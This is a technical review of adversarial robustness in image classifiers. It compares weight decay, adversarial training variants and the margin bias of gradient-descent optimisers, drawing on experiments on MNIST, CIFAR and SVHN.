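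The same thing happened when Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s. The tilt grew from about 4° under the strongest regularisation to about 83° under the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. As regularisation weakens towards that lowest error, the boundary gains accuracy by tilting, so reducing the tilt to avoid adversarial examples would make it less accurate. With still weaker regularisation, tilt and test error rise together, and a less tilted boundary would be both more accurate and more robust. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from adversarial examples of this avoidable kind, because the perturbations that fool them look so similar to those found under weak regularisation. Galloway and colleagues' claim about overfitting builds on this hypothesis.

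However, L2 regularisation prevented tilting only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin normalised each pixel before training, the best regularised classifier had a test error of only 1.2%, but its weights, converted back to pixels, were tilted by about 86°. Normalising magnifies pixels that hardly vary, so a small weight on such a pixel after normalisation is equivalent to a very large one before it. The later layers of a deep network also work on transformed inputs, so a penalty on their weights could fail for the same reason. Tanay and Griffin wrote that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

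### Strong decay in a small network

Two years later, Tanay and Griffin extended the argument to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is linear within a region around each image. In that region, its score equals the length of the score's gradient times the approximate distance to the boundary, so the gradient corresponds to w in a linear model. If weight decay in every layer shortens this gradient, images that the network already classifies correctly still contribute to the loss, and training continues to increase their distance from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin therefore describe high weight decay as "a simple form of adversarial training".

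Galloway and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks. In a ReLU network with l layers, no biases and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a layer), multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by cˡ. Halving the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its scores by 16. As in a linear classifier, shrinking the weights leaves the predicted labels the same but lets more of the training images influence the weights.

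The comparison with adversarial training is loose, because weight decay still only rescales the loss and does not search for harmful perturbations. The argument also relies on a linear approximation of the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which can be badly wrong if the network is nonlinear between the two.

To test the idea, Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the ten MNIST digits. The copies differed only in their decay coefficient, 0.0001 in one and 0.1 in the other. Strong decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and almost closed the gap between training and test error. Because decay also lowers a network's confidence in all its predictions, they rescaled the outputs so that both networks had the same median confidence on the test set. They then took one image of each digit and changed it along the gradient until the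 network classified it as the next digit, 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on.

Fooling the network with strong decay took perturbations with a larger L2 norm, and people could make more sense of them. This was more encouraging than the result from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had found no benefit from L1 decay on maxout networks, though the penalty and the network were different. The demonstration used ten images and did not measure accuracy under attack across the test set. It also counts against the simplest version of the overfitting account, since the attack still succeeded on a network that hardly overfitted by the usual measure.

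In Tanay and Griffin's experience, weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear, and they thought this might be a fundamental obstacle.

### A four-layer network against a WideResNet

Galloway and colleagues were more optimistic. On CIFAR-10, they compared a four-layer convolutional network of 184,800 parameters with the 32-layer WideResNet that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, which has about 250 times as many parameters. They gave the small network L2 decay with a coefficient of 0.001 and limited its first layer to 32 filters, about the largest number at which regularisation could still prevent it from memorising training images.

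Under PGD with 20 steps, the small network was more accurate than the WideResNet only for ε above about 40/255. By 16/255, the small network's accuracy had dropped to around 15%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Neither network is much better than chance when the small one overtakes the WideResNet, and perturbations that large may also change what the picture shows.

The small network's clearest advantage came when Galloway and colleagues swapped the values of randomly chosen pixels, treating red, green and blue separately. It overtook the adversarially trained WideResNet once they had swapped about 11% of the values. At 26%, the small network classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for that WideResNet and 15.4% for one without adversarial training. The swaps do not depend on the model, so they test tolerance to random damage rather than to an attacker. People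 can still recognise the images, which makes this lead more meaningful than the one under PGD.

They also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a white-box attack that makes large changes to a few input values. At each step, it calculates which pair of values would most move the prediction towards a chosen wrong class and sets both to the extreme of their range. It stops when the network predicts that class or when it reaches its limit on changes. They attacked each image once for each of the nine wrong classes, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

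| Allowance | Images | Small network | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of values | 10 | 20% | 33% |
| 2% | 10 | 52% | 58% |
| 3% | 10 | 69% | 81% |
| 4% | 10 | 81% | 86% |
| 5% | 10 | 88% | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 26.9% | 28.4% |

The small network did better in every row, even though the test included images that it misclassified before the attack. But ten images give only 90 attempts, and when Galloway and colleagues used a hundred images, the lead at the 1% allowance shrank from 13 points to 1.5. A 1.5-point difference is too small to show that either network resists the attack better.

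It is harder to determine how much accuracy the small network loses on clean images, because Galloway and colleagues plot clean accuracy without printing the numbers. They do say that it is lower than the WideResNet's. It was presumably at least 63.1%, the accuracy with 26% of the values swapped. In the earlier *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) trained a similar small network that reached 56%, which they put 31.7 points behind the WideResNet. That places the WideResNet at 87% or 88%.

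The earlier network, which had both PGD training and strong decay, kept 72% of its clean accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while the WideResNet kept a little over half. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* presents the 72% as excellent robustness for a network with 1.5% as many parameters as the WideResNet. But dividing by clean accuracy favours a network that was less accurate to begin with, and the WideResNet still classified more of the test images correctly under the attack, 45.8% compared with about 40%.

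### Fooling images

A classifier can also be confident about inputs that show nothing. To make a fooling image, one starts from random noise and repeatedly changes it to raise the probability of a chosen class. Ideally, the model becomes confident only if the noise turns into a plausible picture of that class. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* reports that the WideResNet, with or without adversarial training, reached 100% confidence in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes while the images still looked mostly like noise.

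When Galloway and colleagues did this with their four-layer networks, the noise gradually came to look like training images without the fine detail. The network with decay classified the resulting images with 41% to 81% confidence. When the test used only one gradient step, the WideResNet was more than twice as confident as the small network at every perturbation size.

Weight decay does not seem to explain the lower confidence, because the same small network was even less confident without it, at 32% to 63%. Galloway and colleagues trained the small networks with label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions by replacing all-or-nothing training labels with slightly softer ones.

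### How much of this is due to decay?

Weight decay was not the main difference between the two networks, since both had weight decay and adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues trained the small network on ordinary images for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and then on PGD examples for another 200, with the same bound of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues had used. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* also describes retraining the WideResNet with ten to a hundred times more weight decay.

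The networks differed in depth, number of parameters and details of training, and any of these could account for the results. For instance, the small network's first-layer filters each cover 8 by 8 pixels, while a WideResNet's cover 3 by 3. Scattered errors partly cancel when a smooth filter sums over 64 positions, so filter size alone might explain some of the tolerance to swapped pixels.

Galloway and colleagues also trained the small network in the same way but without decay, which isolates the effect of decay. Under PGD, decay usually added between 3 and 6 percentage points of accuracy for ε below 16/255, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without decay was more accurate. The two curves had similar slopes below 16/255, so decay raised accuracy without making it decline more gradually. This gain is real, but it differs from what the case for decay leads us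 to expect, namely that the gain would be largest for perturbations beyond those used in training.

The result for swapped pixels fits the case better. Decay helped at every proportion, most clearly below 20% and between 40% and 90%. Training had not included swapped pixels, so decay improved tolerance to an unfamiliar fault. Decay also smoothed the first-layer filters, which were highly textured without it, and reduced some to exactly zero. Galloway and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned simple, general features such as edges and colours.

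They also observed that accuracy fell more gradually under PGD in models that fitted the clean data less well, for example because they were trained with SGD instead of Adam. This agrees with their preference for underfitting over overfitting, but the more gradual fall may also be partly because a model with low clean accuracy starts closer to chance.

Large networks may not be able to benefit from strong decay at all. In the earlier paper, the WideResNet's test accuracy did not exceed 30% when it was retrained with the increased decay, although the coefficient was still smaller than the one used for the small network. The other settings were unchanged, and a different learning rate might have helped. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* recommends starting with a small network that can withstand strong regularisation and adding capacity step by step. That paper leaves open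 whether the robustness would survive those additions.

### Decay without adversarial training

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor ran a cleaner test for their fault-tolerance paper. They used SGD to train two four-layer networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, one with an L2 coefficient of 0.01 and the other without weight decay. Clean accuracy was 90% with decay and 94% without. They then tested both networks on iterative L2 and L∞ attacks, rotations, and smooth image deformations. Performance generally declined more gradually in the network with decay. For the L∞ attack, they highlight perturbations with a Euclidean length roughly 3% to 11% of the image's.

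They also measured how many bits of information the predicted label gives about the true label. Under an attack that pushed every digit towards the next one, the information fell by about 0.5 bits with weight decay and 0.75 without, before rising again. It rises because a strong enough attack turns nearly every 5, for example, into a 6, so a prediction of 6 reliably indicates a 5.

The fooling images also differed between the two networks. Weight decay is a better explanation here than in the CIFAR-10 experiment because it was the only difference in training. Galloway and colleagues started from noise and changed the images until each network assigned full confidence to each class in turn. The network with decay produced clearly visible digits, while the other produced noisy patterns in which only some digits were faintly visible. When they gave the noisy patterns to the network with decay,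 its top class led the next by only 28 percentage points on average.

This experiment supports the case for decay more directly than the comparison with the WideResNet, although it covers only one small network of each kind and 1,000 test images. It fits the overfitting explanation less well. If decay had only prevented overfitting, accuracy on clean test images should have risen, as it did for LeNet, but it fell by four points. The decay was probably stronger than the amount that maximises accuracy, in the range where, for a linear model, reducing the tilt further increases distance but lowers accuracy.

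*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) compared deeper networks trained without weight decay and with a standard coefficient of 0.0005. It tested several CIFAR-10 architectures on images with 15 common kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, and decay improved accuracy in every architecture. Some of this gain may simply reflect a better classifier, as the paper elsewhere reports clean accuracies of 94.3% with standard decay and 91.8% without.

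Yang and colleagues relate the improvement to what they call boundary thickness. Along a line from an image to an adversarial example, they measure the length over which the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a chosen amount. Weight decay increased this length. In a linear model, however, the thickness is inversely proportional to ‖w‖₂, so halving the weights doubles it without moving the boundary. Weight decay could therefore increase thickness just by making the probabilities change more slowly, without increasing the input margin.

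Weight decay is provably connected to boundary tilting for linear classifiers on separable data. If every training example has a score of at least 1, each lies at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. A shorter weight vector therefore leaves the boundary less room to tilt away from the direction with the largest margin. Strong decay can push scores below 1, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

Good performance on corrupted images does not imply much resistance to attacks. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The network classified 96.0% of clean images correctly, but only 6.3% under PGD at 4/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. They consider mixup a stronger regulariser than standard weight decay, so decay alone would be unlikely to do much better. Adversarial training probably gave the small CIFAR-10 networks most of their resistance to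 PGD.

Decay can still be useful as part of adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD examples, adding L1 or L2 regularisation reduced the gap between its accuracy on attacked training and test images. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjust the decay coefficient at every training step by comparing the strength of the loss gradient with the size of the weights, and report large improvements in adversarial robustness. These results support the belief that overfitting harms robustness, but the networks here overfit the attacked training images, and decay supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

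## The case for training on attacked inputs

Supporters of adversarial training can accept that weight decay helps it, but they deny that decay, or any other indirect method, can replace it. In their view, a network withstands strong attacks only if training optimises its performance under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, gives them some support. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, reduced nearly all the models not designed for adversarial robustness to less than 10% accuracy. People normally train such models with a variant of gradient descent and a little weight decay, so neither seems enough at its usual settings.

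### Finding the worst perturbation

Finding the worst perturbation within a bound is NP-hard for a deep network, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Adversarial training therefore uses PGD to approximate it, and the trainer holds the resulting δ fixed while updating the weights.

The worst perturbation shifts when the weights change, but this shift has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss, so δ can be held fixed when computing the gradient. If δ is the only worst perturbation, the gradient at x + δ is exactly the gradient of the worst-case loss.

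The argument depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which they took as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Later tests support this conclusion fairly well. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a 28-layer WideResNet by this method against L∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It classified 53.9% of test images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack and 50.8% under a much stronger combination of attacks.

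The attack used in training also has to be reasonably strong. When trained with a single-step attack, the same network reached only 33.5% under the strong combination. It reached 47.8% with two steps, 50.8% with ten and 51.3% with sixteen, so most of the gain came from the second step.

Training on single-step attacks can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet trained on FGSM examples kept 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. At 8/255 its accuracy under attack was zero, although it still classified 84.9% of clean images correctly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network has adapted to the one perturbation that FGSM computes for each image but still misclassifies the image under other nearby perturbations.

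Mądry and colleagues also argued that robust classification needs larger networks. A simple boundary may separate the training images, but adversarial training has to separate the whole ε-balls around them, which can require a more complicated boundary. When they trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, much as a linear classifier does when ε is too large. Gowal and colleagues found that added size still helps in much larger networks. Going from 28 layers to 46 and doubling the width raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 53.2%. This is some evidence against the advice to start from a small, heavily regularised network, at least for perturbations of this size.

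### The re-evaluations of 2018

Much of the distrust of indirect defences comes from a series of failures. A gradient attack works only if the gradient points towards harmful perturbations. Rounding the pixel values before classification makes the computed gradient zero almost everywhere, and transforming the image at random makes the gradient noisy. PGD then finds few harmful perturbations, but misclassified images may be as close to the original as before.

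Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on the effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, by replacing the steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations or by averaging the gradient over the random choices. The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

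Weak attacks can also overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Gowal and colleagues list adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training with a modified loss, among the defences that stronger attacks later broke. They also trained a large network with another variant, MART, which puts extra emphasis on misclassified examples. The network's accuracy was 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

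Weight decay was not one of the nine defences, and it is not designed to block gradients. The failures of 2018 are therefore a reason to test every method with strong attacks, but they are not evidence against decay. However, networks trained with ordinary amounts of decay do very badly under those attacks, which is evidence that decay is not a complete defence.

At least one paper claims that an indirect method has caught up. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes a purification defence, which tries to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it, and reports robust accuracy generally on par with the best methods that use no extra training data. Some of the defences that failed in 2018 worked in a similar way, so the claim needs to be tested with attacks designed around the purification step. Even if it holds,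 it would not support the case for weight decay or gradient descent alone, because the robustness would come from processing the input.

### Current results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed norm and bound. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected its 186 adversarially trained models and compared them with models trained in the ordinary way. The most robust model in each category was:

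| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger photographs. All four models use MeanSparse, which modifies an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so results from the past two years may be higher.

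Scores in the first row have risen steadily. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, under a weaker attack. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues reached 57.2% with the standard training set and 65.9% with half a million additional images. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.7% for a 2023 network whose training set included images from a generative model. Nobody has reported scores close to these for weight decay alone. A network that ignores its input would score 10%.

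Training on attacked inputs lowers accuracy on clean images. The best CIFAR-10 model under L∞ attacks is 5.9 percentage points behind the best ordinary classifier, and the best ImageNet model is 12.2 points behind. Some of this gap is due to the choice of architecture. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points. Under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the gap can almost disappear. The top model is slightly more accurate on clean images than an ordinary network of a related but smaller design, although the comparison is not quite fair.

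These results show how well adversarial training works against perturbations of the norm and roughly the size that the developers targeted during training. This is a narrower achievement than making performance decline slowly under perturbations of any kind.

### Weight decay as an ingredient

Gowal and colleagues also measured how much adversarial training depends on weight decay. They trained the same 28-layer WideResNet with six different decay coefficients, keeping all other settings fixed. The perturbation bound was again 8/255 in L∞.

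| Decay coefficient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.7% | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.00005 | 85.0% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| 0.0001 | 85.0% | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| 0.0005 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 0.001 | 85.2% | 50.4% | 58.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.5% | 47.6% | 55.1% |

The best weight decay coefficient was 0.0005, and removing decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points. Galloway and colleagues found a similar gain from decay, 3 to 6 points, for their four-layer network, which suggests that the benefit does not depend much on network size. Most of the other refinements that Gowal and colleagues tried helped less. The exact coefficient hardly matters between 0.0001 and 0.001, where the differences without extra images are barely larger than the variation between repeated runs.

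Clean accuracy fell by about six points without weight decay, so decay was not trading accuracy for robustness here. With decay set to 0.005, clean accuracy and robustness were both lower again. The strong decay that Galloway and colleagues recommend is evidently too much for a large network, even one trained on attacked images.

Removing weight decay still lowered the score by 4.8 points even with half a million additional images. This suggests that decay does more than make up for a shortage of data, since the extra images should otherwise have made it much less useful. But another classifier labeled those images, some of them wrongly, and decay may have limited the damage from those errors.

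### Robust overfitting

After a certain point in adversarial training, a network's accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise while its accuracy on attacked test images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and found that stopping training early improved robust accuracy about as much as several more elaborate methods did. Gowal and colleagues kept the best network from each run and still lost 0.6 points when they trained for 400 epochs instead of 200.

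Ghiasi and colleagues trained WideResNets against PGD on CIFAR-10 with 17 weight decay coefficients. With weak decay, robust accuracy on held-out images peaked and then fell during training. Strong decay prevented the fall but also kept the network from fitting the training images, so its robust accuracy was low throughout. The best fixed coefficient, 0.00089, was a compromise that still allowed some overfitting.

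They concluded that the right amount of decay changes during training, and replaced the fixed coefficient by one that they recompute at every step:

λₜ = c · ‖gₜ‖ / ‖θₜ‖

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α(gₜ + λₜθₜ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the cross-entropy on the attacked batch, and c is a constant that the trainer chooses, typically 0.022. The decay part of the update has length λₜ‖θₜ‖, which equals c‖gₜ‖, so with c = 0.022 decay contributes 2.2% as much to every step as the loss gradient does. If the weights have length 7 and the gradient has length 0.7, λₜ is 0.0022, and if the gradient doubles, so does λₜ. In practice, the trainer smooths λₜ slightly over successive steps.

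With a fixed weight decay coefficient, either the decay or the loss gradient can overwhelm the other. Ghiasi and colleagues keep them in balance by scaling decay with the gradient. Decay becomes stronger when the gradient is large, which they expect to keep training away from steep minima and early overfitting. It weakens when the gradient is small, so it does not keep shrinking weights that already fit the data well.

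Under this rule, if every step used the whole training set, the loss gradient and the decay could cancel only where both were zero, because one is always 2.2% as long as the other. Decay would change the path of training but not the kind of point where it could stop. With small batches, gradients from different batches partly cancel on average but their lengths do not, so decay keeps some influence on where training stops. Its strength late in training then depends on how much the gradients differ between batches. This may be why the method also helps with mislabelled images, which produce large gradients that conflict with the rest. When Ghiasi and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100, adaptive decay gave about 4 percentage points more accuracy than fixed decay in ordinary training.

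For adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adaptive weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. The final weights had one-fifth the norm. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 22.5% to 27.2%. The robust accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 was only half a point when training and testing at 2/255, and 3.7 points at 16/255. On ImageNet, where training with fixed decay did not overfit, adaptive and fixed decay performed about equally well.

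The CIFAR-10 gain looks smaller next to the results of Gowal and colleagues, who got 50.8% robust accuracy from the same architecture with fixed decay. They lowered the learning rate in two large steps, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues lowered it gradually along a cosine curve. When Gowal and colleagues tried a cosine curve, their robust accuracy dropped to 47.5%. Adaptive decay may therefore owe some of its gain to compensating for a learning-rate schedule that suits adversarial training badly. The experiments show that decay and adversarial training work together, but neither set of results suggests that better decay could make training on attacked inputs unnecessary.

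### Choosing ε for each image

Advocates of weight decay object that adversarial training uses the same perturbation bound ε for every image. Images differ in how close they lie to another class, so a bound that is too large for some may be too small for others. Galloway and colleagues suggested a separate ε for each image, and other researchers have found ways to choose it automatically.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, use a uniform ε for about ten epochs, then give each image its own. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes their rule for adjusting it. If the attack on an image fails at its current ε, the trainer raises that ε by a constant factor for the next epoch, and if the attack succeeds, the trainer lowers it. The values gradually settle near the distance at which the network starts to make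 mistakes. This is meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by not requiring the network to resist impossibly large perturbations of images near a class boundary.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, start from the input margin itself. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ L(θ, x, y)

The first sum runs over the images that the network classifies correctly, and d(x) is the margin of image x. The second runs over the misclassified images, which have no margin to enlarge, and β sets its weight. Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a deep network, so Ding and colleagues estimate it by using PGD with a line search to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They prove that lowering the loss at that perturbation increases the margin. This is in effect adversarial training with ε set to each image's current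 margin, so ε grows as the margin does. Training with a fixed ε maximises only a lower or an upper bound on the margin.

Max-margin training comes closer than ordinary adversarial training to optimizing for tolerance without fixing the size of the perturbation, but the trainer still has to choose a norm and the cap d_max. An image whose margin exceeds d_max no longer contributes to the first sum in the objective. Without the cap, training could keep lowering the objective by widening margins that were already large enough.

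The advantage seems to disappear under strong attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that max-margin training did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. That paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison is not neutral, but its explanation is plausible. Both adaptive methods place the attacked image roughly on the decision boundary rather than further into the wrong class. The rule of Balaji and colleagues has another drawback, which is that it reduces ε when an attack succeeds. The network therefore trains on the smallest perturbations for the images where it is weakest, whether the difficulty lies in the image or in the network. This lowers its score on a benchmark with a fixed ε, although someone who cares about the whole robustness curve might accept that.

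Changing ε for all images at once does not achieve much either. Gowal and colleagues raised the training bound from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and gained one point of robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Training for large perturbations

The other objection is that adversarial training breaks down when ε is large. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, where guessing would give 10%.

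Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, attribute much of the difficulty of training at large bounds to the labels. At 16/255, an attack can make a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, yet standard adversarial training still uses the label "frog". Other perturbations at the same bound leave the picture easy to recognise, so one cannot simply ignore all perturbations beyond 8/255.

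Their solution is to treat the two kinds of perturbation differently. During training they raise ε gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255 they train in a fairly standard way, asking the network to make the same prediction for the attacked image as for the clean one. Beyond that, they alternate between two kinds of batch:

- For the first, they run an ordinary attack at a bound of 16/255 or more. Against a network that is already fairly robust, such attacks tend to make the image look like another class. The training target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the clean image and for this strongly perturbed one, so the network may change its prediction somewhat.
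- For the second, the attack has to raise the loss while keeping the image perceptually similar to the original, according to a learned measure called LPIPS. Here the target is the prediction for the clean image.

The table compares their method with ordinary PGD training and with TRADES, a variant that adds a penalty to the clean loss based on how much an attack changes the prediction. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under GAMA, a strong gradient attack.

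| Training method and bound | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| Addepalli and colleagues, 16/255 | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

Doubling the bound made TRADES worse at every perturbation size, even the one it had trained for, which is the failure critics describe. PGD training, by contrast, lost 16 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy declined much more gradually as perturbations grew, and at 16/255 it was the best of the five. For someone who wants a flat robustness curve and can accept lower clean accuracy, a larger ε worked roughly as intended.

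Addepalli and colleagues' method kept nearly all the clean accuracy and was more robust at both perturbation sizes than methods trained at 8/255. In a larger network, it reached 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 26.6% at 16/255. The strongest competing method reached 56.2% and 23.1%, with the same clean accuracy.

Addepalli and colleagues did not beat plain PGD training at 16/255, and their ablations indicate why. Without the mixed targets and the perceptual measure, accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%. The two additions therefore raise clean accuracy but reduce resistance to the strongest attacks somewhat. They consider this reasonable because some of those attacks change what a person would see. They prefer to judge performance at 16/255 with attacks that do not use gradients, which mostly leave the image recognisable. But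 PGD training at 16/255 was also slightly ahead under one such attack, by 32.3% to 31.2%.

They exclude 32/255 because, they argue, attacks of that size often change the apparent class and robustness to them has no practical relevance. In their pictures, though, the effect seems to depend on the image. High-contrast images often stayed recognisable under large perturbations, while some low-contrast images already looked like another class under smaller ones.

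## The case for relying on gradient descent alone

Gradient descent on the ordinary loss needs no attack, no ε and no penalty coefficient. For linear classifiers, theory partly supports the hope that its implicit bias leads to wide margins. For deep networks, some theorems support this hope and others count against it.

### Why the boundary moves away from the data

If a linear boundary can separate the two classes of the training data, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up the weights of a separating boundary always lowers it. Under gradient descent, the weights therefore grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in 2018 that their direction converges to the one with the largest L2 margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example.

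The reason is that as the weights grow, the examples near the boundary contribute an ever larger share of the gradient. If two examples have scores of 1 and 5, the nearer one contributes about forty times as much as the other. Once the weights have grown fourfold, the scores are 4 and 20, and the nearer one contributes almost nine million times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary contribute, and the weight vector becomes a weighted sum of those examples, as in a support vector machine.

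In the limit, plain gradient descent behaves like infinitely weak L2 weight decay, because both lead to the maximum-margin boundary. Among all weights that give every example a score of at least 1, those with the smallest L2 norm define this boundary. The weights of logistic regression with a squared L2 penalty tend to the same direction as the penalty's coefficient goes to zero.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) call a classifier maximally robust if it classifies every training example correctly under all perturbations of size up to ε, where ε is the largest value that any classifier of the same type can achieve. The problem determines ε, so nobody has to choose it. For linear models and L2 perturbations, the maximally robust classifier is the maximum-margin one, so gradient descent finds it with no extra computation.

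They add that adversarial training at this largest ε may not find it, because its objective averages the loss over examples. On ten attacked examples, a model that gets all of them barely right, with scores of 0.1, has an average loss of 0.64. A model that gives nine of them a score of 3 and the tenth a score of −0.5 has an average loss of only 0.14, even though it gets the tenth wrong. For a linear model, this problem disappears at smaller values of ε, since scaling up the weights can then drive the loss of every attacked example to zero. But at those values L2 adversarial training adds nothing in the limit, because it subtracts the same ε from every example's distance to the boundary, which leaves the nearest examples and the best direction unchanged.

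Maximal robustness in this sense is weaker than it sounds, because it depends only on the training example closest to the boundary. A few odd images can therefore determine where the boundary goes. Tanay and Griffin trained an unregularised support vector machine on partly noisy images, and barely visible perturbations could fool it. That classifier is close to the one that gradient descent approaches on separable data.

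When a linear model starts from zero weights, gradient descent also moves it from the nearest-centroid direction towards the very different maximum-margin direction. At zero weights every example counts equally in the gradient, so with balanced classes the first step points along the difference between the class means. Very strong L2 decay selects this same direction. Someone who cares more about the distance of typical images from the boundary than about the single nearest one might do better to stop training early.

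### Each descent method favours its own norm

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method measures the size of a step in the weights by some norm and takes the step that lowers the loss most for its size. The L2 norm gives gradient descent. The L∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. The L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

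Gunasekar and colleagues had earlier proved that each method tends to the largest score on the nearest example relative to the method's own norm of w. Faghri and colleagues used this theorem to determine which perturbations each method resists best, since the input margin in any given norm is the score divided by the dual norm of w. Gradient descent gives the largest L2 margin, sign gradient descent the largest L1 margin and coordinate descent the largest L∞ margin. The theorem assumes separable data, an exponential loss, sufficiently small steps and no separate bias term. Later work extends the gradient descent result to the logistic loss and to fully connected networks of several linear layers.

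The two-point dataset from the discussion of linear models illustrates this. Its points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), are in the same class. The margins below are for the nearer point.

| Method | Limiting direction | L∞ margin | L2 margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

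The method that takes sign steps in the weights has the smallest L∞ margin of the three, because it spreads the weight evenly over the coordinates and an L∞ attack can push on all of them at once. Its sign steps therefore give it no special protection against FGSM, which takes a sign step in the input. Choosing an optimiser still means choosing a norm, though the trainer may not notice.

Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, resembles steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. According to Feng and Paudice, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the margin theory to such spectral methods. With two classes and one linear layer, the matrix is a single row, its spectral norm is its Euclidean length, and spectral descent moves in the same directions as gradient descent. With more classes, an L2 perturbation of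 size ε can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2 · ε times the spectral norm, so a preference for small spectral norms should again help mainly against L2 perturbations. This reasoning covers only a single layer, so it is not evidence about deep networks trained with Muon.

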